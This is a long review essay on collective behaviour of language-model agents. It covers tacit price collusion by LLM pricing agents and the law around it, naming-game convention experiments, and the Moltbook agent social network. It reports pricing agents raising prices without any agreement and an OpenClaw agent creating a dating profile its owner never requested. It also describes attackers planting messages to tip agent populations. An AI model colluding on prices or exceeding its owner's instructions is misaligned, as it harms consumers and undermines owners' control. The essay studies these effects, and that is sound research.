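Pricing agents can have the same effect as a price-fixing agreement without making one, and their owners may not know. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks GPT-4 whether it would collude with other sellers, gets the answer no, and uses it in good faith. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But he was speaking about how well companies should understand their pricing technology, and understanding it does not amount to an agreement with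 competitors.

Authorities have had more success in cases where competitors use the same pricing software, which is an arrangement made by people. The Department of Justice sued RealPage, a US company whose software recommends rents to landlords, and published a proposed settlement in 2026. According to Keppo and colleagues, the settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms, on the theory that shared data makes coordination easier.

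Keppo and colleagues see their experiment as direct evidence for that theory, because the markup fell when one seller did not have data on the other's past prices. But many shops display those prices to everyone. The agents in the GPT-4 experiment also relied on each other's visible prices, so a ban on sharing confidential data would not have affected them.

California went further with a law called AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that this includes publicly available data. The law has three main provisions:

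- Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a contract or conspiracy to restrain trade.
- Nobody may use or distribute one while coercing another business to adopt its recommended prices or terms.
- Someone who sues under the state's competition law need only describe facts that make an agreement plausible, and does not have to rule out independent action.

The last provision may matter most in practice. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that a plaintiff in federal court generally has to state facts that exclude the possibility that the sellers acted independently. That is hard for an outsider who can see only their prices. A plaintiff who gets past this first stage may get access to the sellers' records, including the instructions they gave their software.

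The California legislature narrowed the law before passing it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have banned distributing a common pricing algorithm to two or more persons, intending it to set or recommend prices for similar products. Lawmakers also dropped a planned ban on algorithms that use nonpublic competitor data, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis.

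The final law barely affects independent learning. The law firm Paul Weiss says businesses that use their own proprietary pricing tools are unaffected. That would include two shops that had each trained a Q-learning program. The law is less clear about two shops that separately subscribe to the same language model. On a literal reading, they might be using a common pricing algorithm if they give the model each other's prices. But without coercion, a plaintiff would still have to prove that the shops had an agreement, and there was none in the experiments.

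Telling the agents not to collude is another possible remedy, but the results conflict. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, two patient agents cut their prices almost to cost. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found no such benefit from a written prohibition in markets where agents chose quantities, though outside enforcement did reduce collusion. Even where an instruction works, sellers profit from leaving it out, and a regulator would have trouble checking whether they had included it.

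Marketplaces can act against collusion without proving that sellers agreed to it. Johnson and colleagues (cited by Keppo and colleagues) showed that a platform can destabilise collusion among pricing algorithms by steering customers towards cheaper sellers. In the worked example, a shop would then gain more than $7 by undercutting, so keeping prices high would require a longer or harsher punishment.

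## Laboratory populations: how language models form conventions

The pricing experiments had at most five sellers, but researchers have also built much larger simulated societies out of language models. In 2023 Park and colleagues created Generative Agents, a small simulated town, and in 2024 another team presented OASIS, which simulates social media with a million agents. Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, says such simulations have reproduced patterns found in human societies, such as business cycles and polarised opinions. The number of agents can overstate the number of separate decisions, though. AgentTorch modelled COVID-19 in New York City with a million agents, but everyone of the same demographic type shared one decision from the language model. Realistic results also don't prove that the agents behave realistically. Researchers often cite EconAgent, a simulated economy,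 for reproducing Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises. Itkin found that this relation follows from the simulation's bookkeeping and appears whatever the agents decide.

Experiments on conventions have much narrower aims. A convention is a way of doing things that agents follow because others do, such as driving on the left. Researchers study populations of language models without assuming that the agents stand in for people, and they keep the task simple enough to trace how each choice leads to the next.

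### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, which earlier researchers had tried on simple programs and on people. In the standard version of their experiment, 24 agents run on the same language model and play as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent receives a list of ten letters in random order and chooses one, without seeing the other's choice.
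3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, including both choices and the points.
5. The program picks another pair.

The instructions describe a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2". They do not mention a population or reveal that the partner keeps changing. Agents cannot see what the rest of the group chooses, and they earn no points for agreement across the group.

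Ashery and colleagues measured how an agent running Llama 3.1 70B chooses between two letters, Q and M, after different short histories. After a match, the agent repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch in its first meeting, it switched 97.3% of the time. The table applies these measurements to four agents over five rounds. Each agent's first choice is decided by coin toss, and after that it makes its most likely choice.

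| Round | Pair | Choices | Points for each | What each will probably choose next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | Q and M | −50 | A switches to M (95%), B switches to Q (over 99%) |
| 2 | C and D | M and M | +100 | Both stay with M (99%) |
| 3 | A and C | M and M | +100 | Both stay with M (over 99%) |
| 4 | B and D | Q and M | −50 | B switches to M (85%), D switches to Q (84%) |
| 5 | A and B | M and M | +100 | Both stay with M |

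After five rounds, A, B and C favour M. D is about to abandon M because its last partner chose Q and it cannot see that the others favour M.

B and D swapped letters in round 4. If agents always did this after a mismatch, the number about to choose Q would never change and the group would never agree. But D had a 16% chance of staying with M, in which case B's switch would have brought all four into agreement. B could also have stayed with Q while D switched to it, which would have given Q another supporter. Each of these combinations had about a 13% chance. Small accidents like these can give one letter a lead. More agents then meet partners who choose it, and their memories fill with successful matches, which makes them less likely to change.

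All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested reached a shared convention. Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so within 15 population rounds, while Llama 2 70B, the oldest, took longer. A population round includes more plays in a larger group, so agents play about equally often per round whatever the group's size. Llama 3 70B also reached agreement in groups of 200 and with all 26 letters to choose from. The larger groups needed about as many population rounds as the smaller ones.

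Language models often agree faster than the simple programs in the classical naming game, whose agents keep a list of every word they have heard. If the listener already has the speaker's word on its list, both agents delete all their other words; otherwise, the listener adds the word. The number of meetings needed to reach agreement grows with the number of agents, N, as N^(3/2), so a group four times as large needs eight times as many meetings. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) measured a median of 2,076 meetings for the classical game. Every language model that reached agreement was faster, from twice as fast for Qwen2.5-7B to 28 times as fast for the quickest model.

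*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) suggests a reason. In its version of the game, a language model reads its own list and the speaker's word, then answers yes or no. Sometimes it answers yes to a word it has never heard, discards its list and adopts the new word, which the study calls a repaint. A classical agent can't do this, because it always keeps its other words when it hears a new one. The agents in the worked example do something similar when they adopt a partner's letter after one mismatch. Models also make the opposite error and reject a word that is on their list, which slows agreement.

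### Preferences that appear only in the group

Ashery and colleagues found that some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable and each should win equally often. They first asked single agents with empty memories to choose between Q and M thousands of times, then let groups play the game 40 times for each model.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M |
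|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the single agents had a statistically significant preference, and those on Llama 3 chose M slightly less than half the time, yet every Llama 3 group settled on M. Claude's split of 26 to 14 is less convincing, because forty tosses of a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

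The preference comes from how agents react to mixed experiences. An agent running Llama 3.1 returns to M 85% of the time after failing first with M and then with Q, but returns to Q only 45% of the time after failing first with Q and then with M. These figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. By their third meeting, agents choose M 56% of the time overall. They therefore encounter M and succeed with it more often, which strengthens the preference.

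"No individual bias" means only that an agent has no preference before it has played. The individual model already reacts differently to Q and M, but this has no effect until interaction gives the agent a history. An evaluation that starts each test with an empty memory would therefore miss the difference, though testing one agent with every possible memory could reveal it.

The effect varies considerably with the names available. Llama 3 groups chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which is close to chance. When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, but this reflected individual bias, because single agents already preferred A by a wide margin.

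The preference can appear without fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been fine-tuned, using two random strings of characters between which the model was initially neutral, and a preference appeared by the second meeting. In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that interaction can also strengthen or override an individual preference. The effect of group size was non-linear and differed between models, so a test on a small group may not predict what a large one will do.

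### How a committed minority can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues tested how large a committed minority, a group of agents that always choose the same option, must be to change a convention. They filled every ordinary agent's memory with successful matches on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. For most models, they looked for the smallest number of committed agents that switched the whole group to the other letter within 30 population rounds.

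| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With five committed agents in a group of 24, an ordinary agent has a 5 in 23 chance of meeting one of them next. On average, about one of the five meetings in its memory will be with a committed agent. That can be enough for it to try the new letter, and it may then pass the letter on to agents that have not met the minority. Below the threshold, these agents keep returning to the old convention, and the group stays mixed.

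The letter that groups favoured was also harder to replace. The difference was so extreme for Llama 3.1 that a group that began in complete agreement on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. Claude's groups had the weakest preference, and the share of committed agents needed to change the convention was the same in both directions. Changing Llama 2's convention took a committed majority of 67%.

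Experiments with people, which Baronchelli also worked on, put the threshold at about 25%, but that figure is not a reliable guide for language models. In the 2026 benchmark, two models changed their convention with 20% committed agents, five needed 30% or more, two kept it at every share tested, and two others never formed one. In one run, six committed agents replaced a convention held by a group of 24 after 162 meetings.

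The thresholds come from small numbers of runs, ten for most models and three for Llama 3, whose agents remembered only three meetings. The conventions were also letters that agents had no reason to prefer, and agents might give up a convention less easily if it helped them with their work. But a single committed agent among 48 was enough to change the convention in one case, and Ashery and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit tipping points by planting messages in a population. Security measures that look for large numbers of hostile accounts could miss such an attack.

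### Did the models already know the game?

Two weeks after the study appeared, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) disputed that the conventions were emergent, in a critique titled *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first of their two objections was that the game's rules favour agreement, because after a match the code reduces an agent's stock of words to the one that matched. They argued that it is then trivial that the agent chooses that word again.

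The second objection was data leakage, which occurs when a test resembles material from a model's training. Social scientists have written about coordination games for decades, and a model trained on their work may repeat what players usually do. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked each ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many also predicted convergence, though the models did less well on that question. GPT-4.1's sample answer didn't name the naming game but described its logic correctly.

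Ashery and colleagues had tried to reduce this risk by rewording the instructions and replacing the letters with random strings. Barrie and Törnberg considered these changes inadequate because a model can still recognise the structure of the game. They suggested inventing a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data, but acknowledged that it is hard to find one that also teaches us something interesting about human behaviour. People have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

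In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answered the first objection by pointing out that the rule is a standard part of the naming game and acts only on the pair that has just met. The rule doesn't explain how pairs that have agreed on different letters come to share one. If agents A and B agree on Q while agents C and D agree on M, a strong tendency to repeat successful choices makes the division harder to overcome.

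To address the second objection, Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether the opponent was a single player or a whole population. Every model answered that it was a single player. The models had advised Barrie and Törnberg to lock in the first successful choice, which makes sense for two players but would leave groups within a population stuck on different letters. The experimental agents did not follow this advice rigidly, or they would never have reached global agreement. The researchers add that a model reproducing a known outcome would not abandon an established convention for a committed minority, and that Llama 3.1's drift from Q to M does not match any textbook result.

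These replies deal well with the idea that agents recite the outcome, but less well with the idea that they learned suitable habits in training. Models that had learned to repeat what works and copy their partner after a failure would form conventions and also give way to a persistent minority. The reply partly accepts this, since it calls repeating a successful choice a natural inference from the instructions and says that prior knowledge of this kind would not be a problem. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what has to be new for behaviour to count as emergent.

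The shared convention disappears when agents cannot interact, because single agents choose Q and M about equally often. The exception is the choice of A from the full alphabet, which single agents would make anyway. Distinguishing interaction effects from coincidence can be harder in less controlled settings. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* offers a statistical test for doing so and applies it to a guessing game whose players could not message one another. In the control groups, the players' moves showed strong patterns over time but little alignment between players.

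On the second test, the researchers asked each agent to maximise its own points and rewarded it for matching its partner. They did not ask for agreement across the group, but the reward made it likely, so a sceptic could reasonably say that they partly asked for the result.

The answer to the third test depends on the pattern. Training may well have taught the models to copy a partner, and agreement within groups follows fairly directly from that habit. Training on human writing about coordination games explains much less well why Llama 3 groups always prefer M to Q, or why Claude 3.5 needs five committed agents and Llama 2 needs sixteen. These last two results are the study's best evidence of emergence, although the public debate has mostly been about the conventions themselves.

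One way to avoid the dispute is to give agents no recognisable game. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, put agents in groups of three with very short instructions and no context carried over from earlier turns. The agents could send messages and edit a shared store of text that steadily decayed, so text lasted only if the agents maintained it. They began to cooperate without being told to. But cooperation is so common in human writing that the experiment can't fully rule out the influence of training.

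### Whether large groups can agree

Agents in the naming game cannot see the group, but in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent sees everyone's opinion. Half the agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z", names chosen because they mean nothing. A program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents earned no points and had no memory.

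The state of a group is given by m, the number of agents supporting k minus the number supporting z, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when everyone supports z, to 1, when everyone supports k. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose k closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force, because it measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

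Suppose 30 agents out of 50 support k, so that m is 0.2. If β is 0, an agent ignores the others and chooses k half the time. If β is 1, it chooses k 60% of the time, the same as k's current share, so the majority does not tend to grow. If β is 3, it chooses k 77% of the time, and the majority grows quickly. A majority therefore lasts only if β is above 1.

Complete agreement needs more than that. Even when everyone else supports k, an agent chooses z with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N agents, about N × e^(−2β) will break away on average each time everyone has had a turn. This number falls below one when β is greater than ½ ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. A group of 50 therefore needs a β of about 2 to reach and keep full agreement, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5.

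For most models, β also fell as the list of opinions got longer, so larger groups had a weaker majority force even though they needed a stronger one. At the critical group size, the majority force equals the force needed. Beyond that size, the expected time to full agreement grows exponentially with the number of agents, so in practice the group never fully agrees.

De Marzo and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all released by mid-2024. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agreed in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The critical size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was above 1,000, the largest size they tried. When 150 agents running Llama 3 70B split up after every disagreement, they formed small, stable groups, including one of 25.

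The study compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 personal relationships. The phrase "beyond human scale" in the title is based on this comparison, which is loose because the agents maintained no relationships. They only read a list, which people could also do in groups much larger than 200.

Newer models seem less limited by group size. Itkin repeated the measurement with six models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed even a slight majority perfectly, however long the list. DeepSeek's majority force (β) stayed at about 1.9. Itkin reports an infinite critical size for all three, but his test is only whether β stays above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority. De Marzo and colleagues use a stricter standard, by which a β of 1.9 would allow full agreement only in groups of up to about 45. This difference in standards helps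 explain why Itkin puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900, while they put it at 80.

Itkin also investigated why the majority force falls in older models. When he added the total for each opinion to the instructions, GPT-4o's β no longer declined. The model could also tell which opinion was more common in a long list when he asked only that. De Marzo and colleagues found that longer lists made little difference to simple counting. The older models can apparently count the opinions but don't do so reliably when asked only for their own opinion. If so, a platform could remove the limit by displaying a running total, as many social networks already do with likes.

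*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a similar change with Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly, while the models' own bias towards one opinion tended to weaken. In larger groups, other agents' opinions therefore counted for more relative to the model's own preference. The study concludes that large groups are at least as prone as small ones to settle on bad positions. The disagreement in large populations that had looked like a natural safeguard may have been a weakness of older models.

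### Larger and longer experiments

Running a language model for every choice is slow. Itkin estimates that simulating a thousand agents costs tens of dollars and takes tens of hours per run. But in the naming game, an agent's choice depends only on what it remembers. With two letters, each meeting has four possible outcomes, so a memory of five meetings has 4^5, or 1,024, possible contents. Researchers can measure the model's probability of choosing each letter for every possible memory and store the results. Simulated agents then look up their probabilities, as the four agents in the worked example do.

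*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) used such stored responses from four models to simulate populations for up to 100,000 rounds. Each round has as many meetings as there are agents, so a group of 24 could have 2.4 million meetings over 100,000 rounds. The researchers report that simulations using stored responses closely reproduce those with live models.

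Speed also makes it practical to study who meets whom. Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, whereas most real agents deal repeatedly with a limited set of others. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), 16 live agents each had three fixed neighbours and played for up to 1,600 rounds. In such a network, two parts can settle on different letters and have few contacts between them through which either letter could spread. The pattern of connections may matter as much as the number of committed agents, because a well-placed agent can reach parts of the network that others can't.

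Stored responses cover only the situations someone has measured, and the agents can only pick one of two letters. They can't suggest a third letter, ask the others what they are choosing or explain why everyone should switch.

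## Moltbook: how the platform worked and who was posting

Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, on 28 January 2026. Agents there can write anything, and usually only their owners know their instructions, unlike in the naming game, where agents can only pick letters and the researchers write all the instructions. Whether the posts that made Moltbook famous are emergent behaviour depends largely on who was behind them.

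### How agents post

Moltbook resembles the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. People can read everything, but the site has no buttons for them to post, comment or vote. Agents do these things through an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another. To publish a post, an agent sends the title, the text and the name of the submolt. Schlicht said he had not written a line of the site's code and had directed an AI assistant to build it. He also used an AI moderator.

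*Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation by the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The owner tells the agent to read a file of instructions, and it registers itself. The agent receives a key, which works like a password, and a link for its owner. The owner claims the account by confirming an email address and posting a code on X.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer, sends text to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and carries out the commands that come back. It can also use the owner's email, calendar and files. The owner describes the agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md. Moltbook supplies another file, SKILL.md, with instructions for using the site and suggested topics, such as something the agent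 helped its owner with that day.

OpenClaw has a heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at regular intervals without a human prompt. The agent then reads Moltbook, may post or comment, and stops until the next heartbeat. Li gives the minimum interval as four hours. Schlicht put it at about 30 minutes, the interval Moltbook's documentation recommended in October 2026. The owner can also tell the agent to post at any time.

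### From launch to Meta's purchase

More than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and by 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose more than 1,800% in 24 hours.

On 31 January 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. The security firm Wiz had found the same problem. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, outsiders could read and change all of the platform's data, including 1.5 million keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Neowin reported that some of the 4,060 private conversations contained keys to OpenAI's services, and that Wiz could still alter posts after Moltbook first tried to fix the problem. Moltbook went offline, cancelled every agent's key and reopened on 3 February.

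Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the platform had no way to check whether a poster was an AI or "a human with a script". Wired journalist Reece Rogers got in by copying the commands that agents use. Later in February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and keep people out. The test is a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text, with a time limit too short for a person to solve it. But a person can write a script that passes the puzzle to a language model, and then post whatever they like.

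Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum. Li had written in February that the site had largely wound down by the 6th of that month, but it kept running. In October, Exame analysed a sample of 24,538 posts and found that the network had become more technical and much more concentrated. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts in the early, viral phase. References to the lobster religion fell from 16.7% of posts to 0.7%, while posts about building agents rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. The change was sharpest from June, three months after the sale, and Exame does not attribute it to Meta. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* also describes the most popular threads as technical, on topics such as software bugs and permissions. On 6 November, *Quand les réseaux sociaux n'ont même plus besoin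 de nous* (Charles and Gherman, 2026) still described the platform as running.

### Registered, verified and active agents

Moltbook's most quoted figure, the 1.5 million agents it claimed in early February, counts registrations. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing stopped an owner from using a short loop to register thousands of agents.

The number of accounts per owner probably varied widely. Prothom Alo's *এআই এজেন্টদের ‘মল্টবুক’ কী*, a Bangladeshi newspaper article based on BBC reporting, cites one researcher's estimate that about 500,000 of the accounts came from a single address. If one owner created them all, the other owners had an average of about 59 each.

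On 1 October 2026, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 (7.3%) were verified, meaning that their owners had claimed them. Verification links an account to a person, but it doesn't show whether the person or the agent decided what a post said.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. There was about one active agent for every sixteen registrations. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) calls Moltbook a society of more than two million agents, but that figure counts registrations and greatly overstates how many agents were interacting.

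### The viral posts and the first reactions

The lobster religion, Crustafarianism, appeared on 29 January with a post that read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Another widely shared post encouraged agents to create an encrypted language for talking among themselves, and other posts declared humanity obsolete.

Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress moves beyond human control. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, described it as "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. He later called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers. The programmer Simon Willison thought the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data, but he also took the site as evidence that agents had become much more capable within a few months.

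According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, soon found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

Other posts were real but may have followed an owner's script. In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, Cohney (2026) points out that an owner who would enjoy seeing an agent start a religion can put all the details in SOUL.md. He suspected substantial human involvement in Crustafarianism because of its structure and how widely it spread, but he was judging from the posts and did not measure anything. He also observed that language models tend to drift towards cosmic themes when left alone for long enough, so an agent could start posting about consciousness unprompted.

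### Li's timing method

Li looked for signs of human prompting in the timing of posts. He reasoned that an agent woken by its heartbeat should post at even intervals, while a person prompts an agent whenever they choose. He measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the mean gap.

Suppose one agent's gaps between posts are 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes. The mean is 30 minutes and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another agent has gaps of 2, 5, 90 and 23 minutes. Its mean is also 30, but its standard deviation is about 36, so its coefficient is about 1.2. Dividing by the mean lets researchers compare agents that post every half-hour with agents that post twice a day.

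Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's first two weeks. He could classify only the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, which left out 82%. He ignored comments because agents can reply at once when someone mentions them, whatever their heartbeat. He had published an earlier version five days before, with fewer posts and a minimum of three per agent, and the results changed considerably:

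| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Share of agents, 7 February version | Share of agents, 12 February version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

Li attributes the change to leaving out comments and following the agents for longer.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent can wake at regular times without posting at regular times. If it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of what it did before, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). This is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its heartbeats. If it posts on half of them, the coefficient is about 0.71, which Li counts as unclear.

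An agent's coefficient can also exceed 1.0 without any prompting. Suppose an agent posts every half-hour, but its owner switches off the computer overnight. Each day then has 31 gaps of half an hour and one of eight and a half hours, which gives a coefficient of about 1.9. Li would classify this agent as human-influenced, although the owner never chose when or what it posted.

Timing does not prove that an agent acts independently, because a person can schedule prompts. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments Li had collected by 5 February, and they posted almost all of theirs on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, they typically did so 12 seconds apart. Li takes this as evidence of a script, but the wording of the comments varied so much that he could not tell whether one person or several were behind it.

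### How well the cross-checks support it

Li compared timing with two other possible signs of human involvement: wording that suggested promotion or an assigned task, and ownership by an X account with no followers, which someone might have created just for Moltbook. In the first version, both signs became more common as timing became less regular. For example, 18.3% of the most regular agents had owners without followers, compared with 28.5% of the most irregular.

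These relationships disappeared in the revised version, which had more agents but a cruder measure of wording. Li concludes that timing, wording and ownership capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be true, but wording and ownership no longer support his interpretation of timing.

Li therefore relies mainly on the shutdown. Since Moltbook had cancelled every key, agents could return only after their owners set them up again. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of agents overall. But the 36.9% is left over from the earlier version of the paper, and the overall share in the revised version is 54.8%, so the difference is smaller than it looks. He also writes that heartbeat-driven agents came back before the human-prompted ones, which is the opposite of his main claim.

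The length of the shutdown is uncertain too. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the start and end times he gives are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere he mentions 1 February, and a start on that date would fit the 44 hours, but his data include comments from 2 February, when the site should have been offline. He did the whole study in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

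The shutdown also affects the coefficient directly. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two days on either side of the 44-hour gap would have 24 gaps of four hours and one of 44, giving a coefficient of about 1.4. Li describes removing gaps shorter than a second but does not mention removing the shutdown gap. Agents that posted before the shutdown and returned straight after it would therefore tend to look irregular, whether or not anyone was prompting them. This could explain much of the 87.7%.

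Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with this. He classified 47.9% of agents as autonomous in the days just after the restart and 39.3% a few days later, compared with 15.3% over the full two weeks. But a short period also leaves less time for irregular posting to show up, so the shutdown may not explain the whole difference.

### Where the viral posts came from

Li searched for keywords on six themes, found the earliest matching post for each, and checked the timing of the agent that wrote it. He also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown. He assumed that themes kept going by human prompting would fade when owners had to set up their agents again.

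| Theme | Timing of the first agent | Share of posts before the shutdown, relative to after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 times | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 times | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5 times | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2 times | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Too few posts | 3.9 times | Suggested by the platform |
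| Secret languages | Too few posts | 1.6 times | Mixed |

No theme began with an agent that Li classified as autonomous. This is weak evidence, because only four of the six agents had enough posts to classify, and autonomous agents made up 15.3% of the classified population. Four agents picked at random from that population would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847^4 ≈ 0.51).

The earliest keyword match also may not be the source of a viral story. The keywords for consciousness included "existence", and those for hostility included "humans are". The first match for consciousness was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks a person probably wrote the post because it is so sophisticated, but language models can easily produce text like that.

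The decline after the shutdown is also hard to interpret. In his first version, Li rated hostility to humans as mixed. He then added a rule that a theme counts as human-seeded if its share of posts falls by more than half, which changed the rating to human-seeded. Talk of "my human" also fell by more than half, but Li made an exception for it because the phrase appears in Moltbook's SKILL.md file. Some themes may also have faded because the novelty wore off.

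### What is known about authorship

People could post as agents, and at least one journalist did. A small number of owners controlled a very large number of accounts, and some of the most famous screenshots were marketing or showed posts that never existed. A striking post from Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that an agent came up with the idea by itself.

Li's broader conclusion that humans overwhelmingly drove the viral stories is plausible, but his timing data do not establish it. The opposite assumption has even less support. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* states that no human users take part in the interaction, but Moltbook had no way to keep them out when the viral posts appeared.

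Timing cannot detect instructions that an owner wrote in advance. If an owner describes a new religion in SOUL.md and never touches the agent again, the heartbeat will produce evenly spaced posts about that religion. Li's method would classify the agent as autonomous even though a person supplied the idea. Exame likewise concluded that the regular timing of three accounts, which posted roughly every three minutes despite a public limit of one post per half-hour, was a strong sign of automation but did not show who had chosen the content. Exame also found 651 comments that seemed to include leaked instructions or drafts, such as a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment, but these did not show who had written the instructions.

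The second test of emergence, whether a human asked for the pattern, can be hard to apply when an owner's instructions are very general. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to platforms for agents, such as Moltbook. He later found that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening potential matches. Luo had not asked for a dating profile, but joining such a site was arguably within his instructions.

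An investigator trying to find out who was behind a particular post would need the agent's SOUL.md file, the owner's messages to the agent, and the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Moltbook receives only the finished post, and the rest usually stays on the owner's computer. Li proposes experiments in which researchers know which agents people are prompting. These would show how often the timing method is wrong, but they could not recover the instructions behind the January 2026 posts.

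## Moltbook: what the agents did together

Moltbook left a public record of millions of posts, most of them far less dramatic than the ones that went viral. Researchers have used it to study the population as a whole. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia studied the longest period, the site's first eight months, and found many of the statistical patterns seen on human sites. But studies of who replied to whom found very little conversation.

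### How the studies differ

Most studies cover only the first weeks, when the site grew quickly and its rules kept changing. Zhang and colleagues used nine days of data, and *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) used twelve. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets covering the first month. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used its own dataset, which runs until the day before Meta bought the site.

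| Study | Period in 2026 | Posts | Comments | Agents | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
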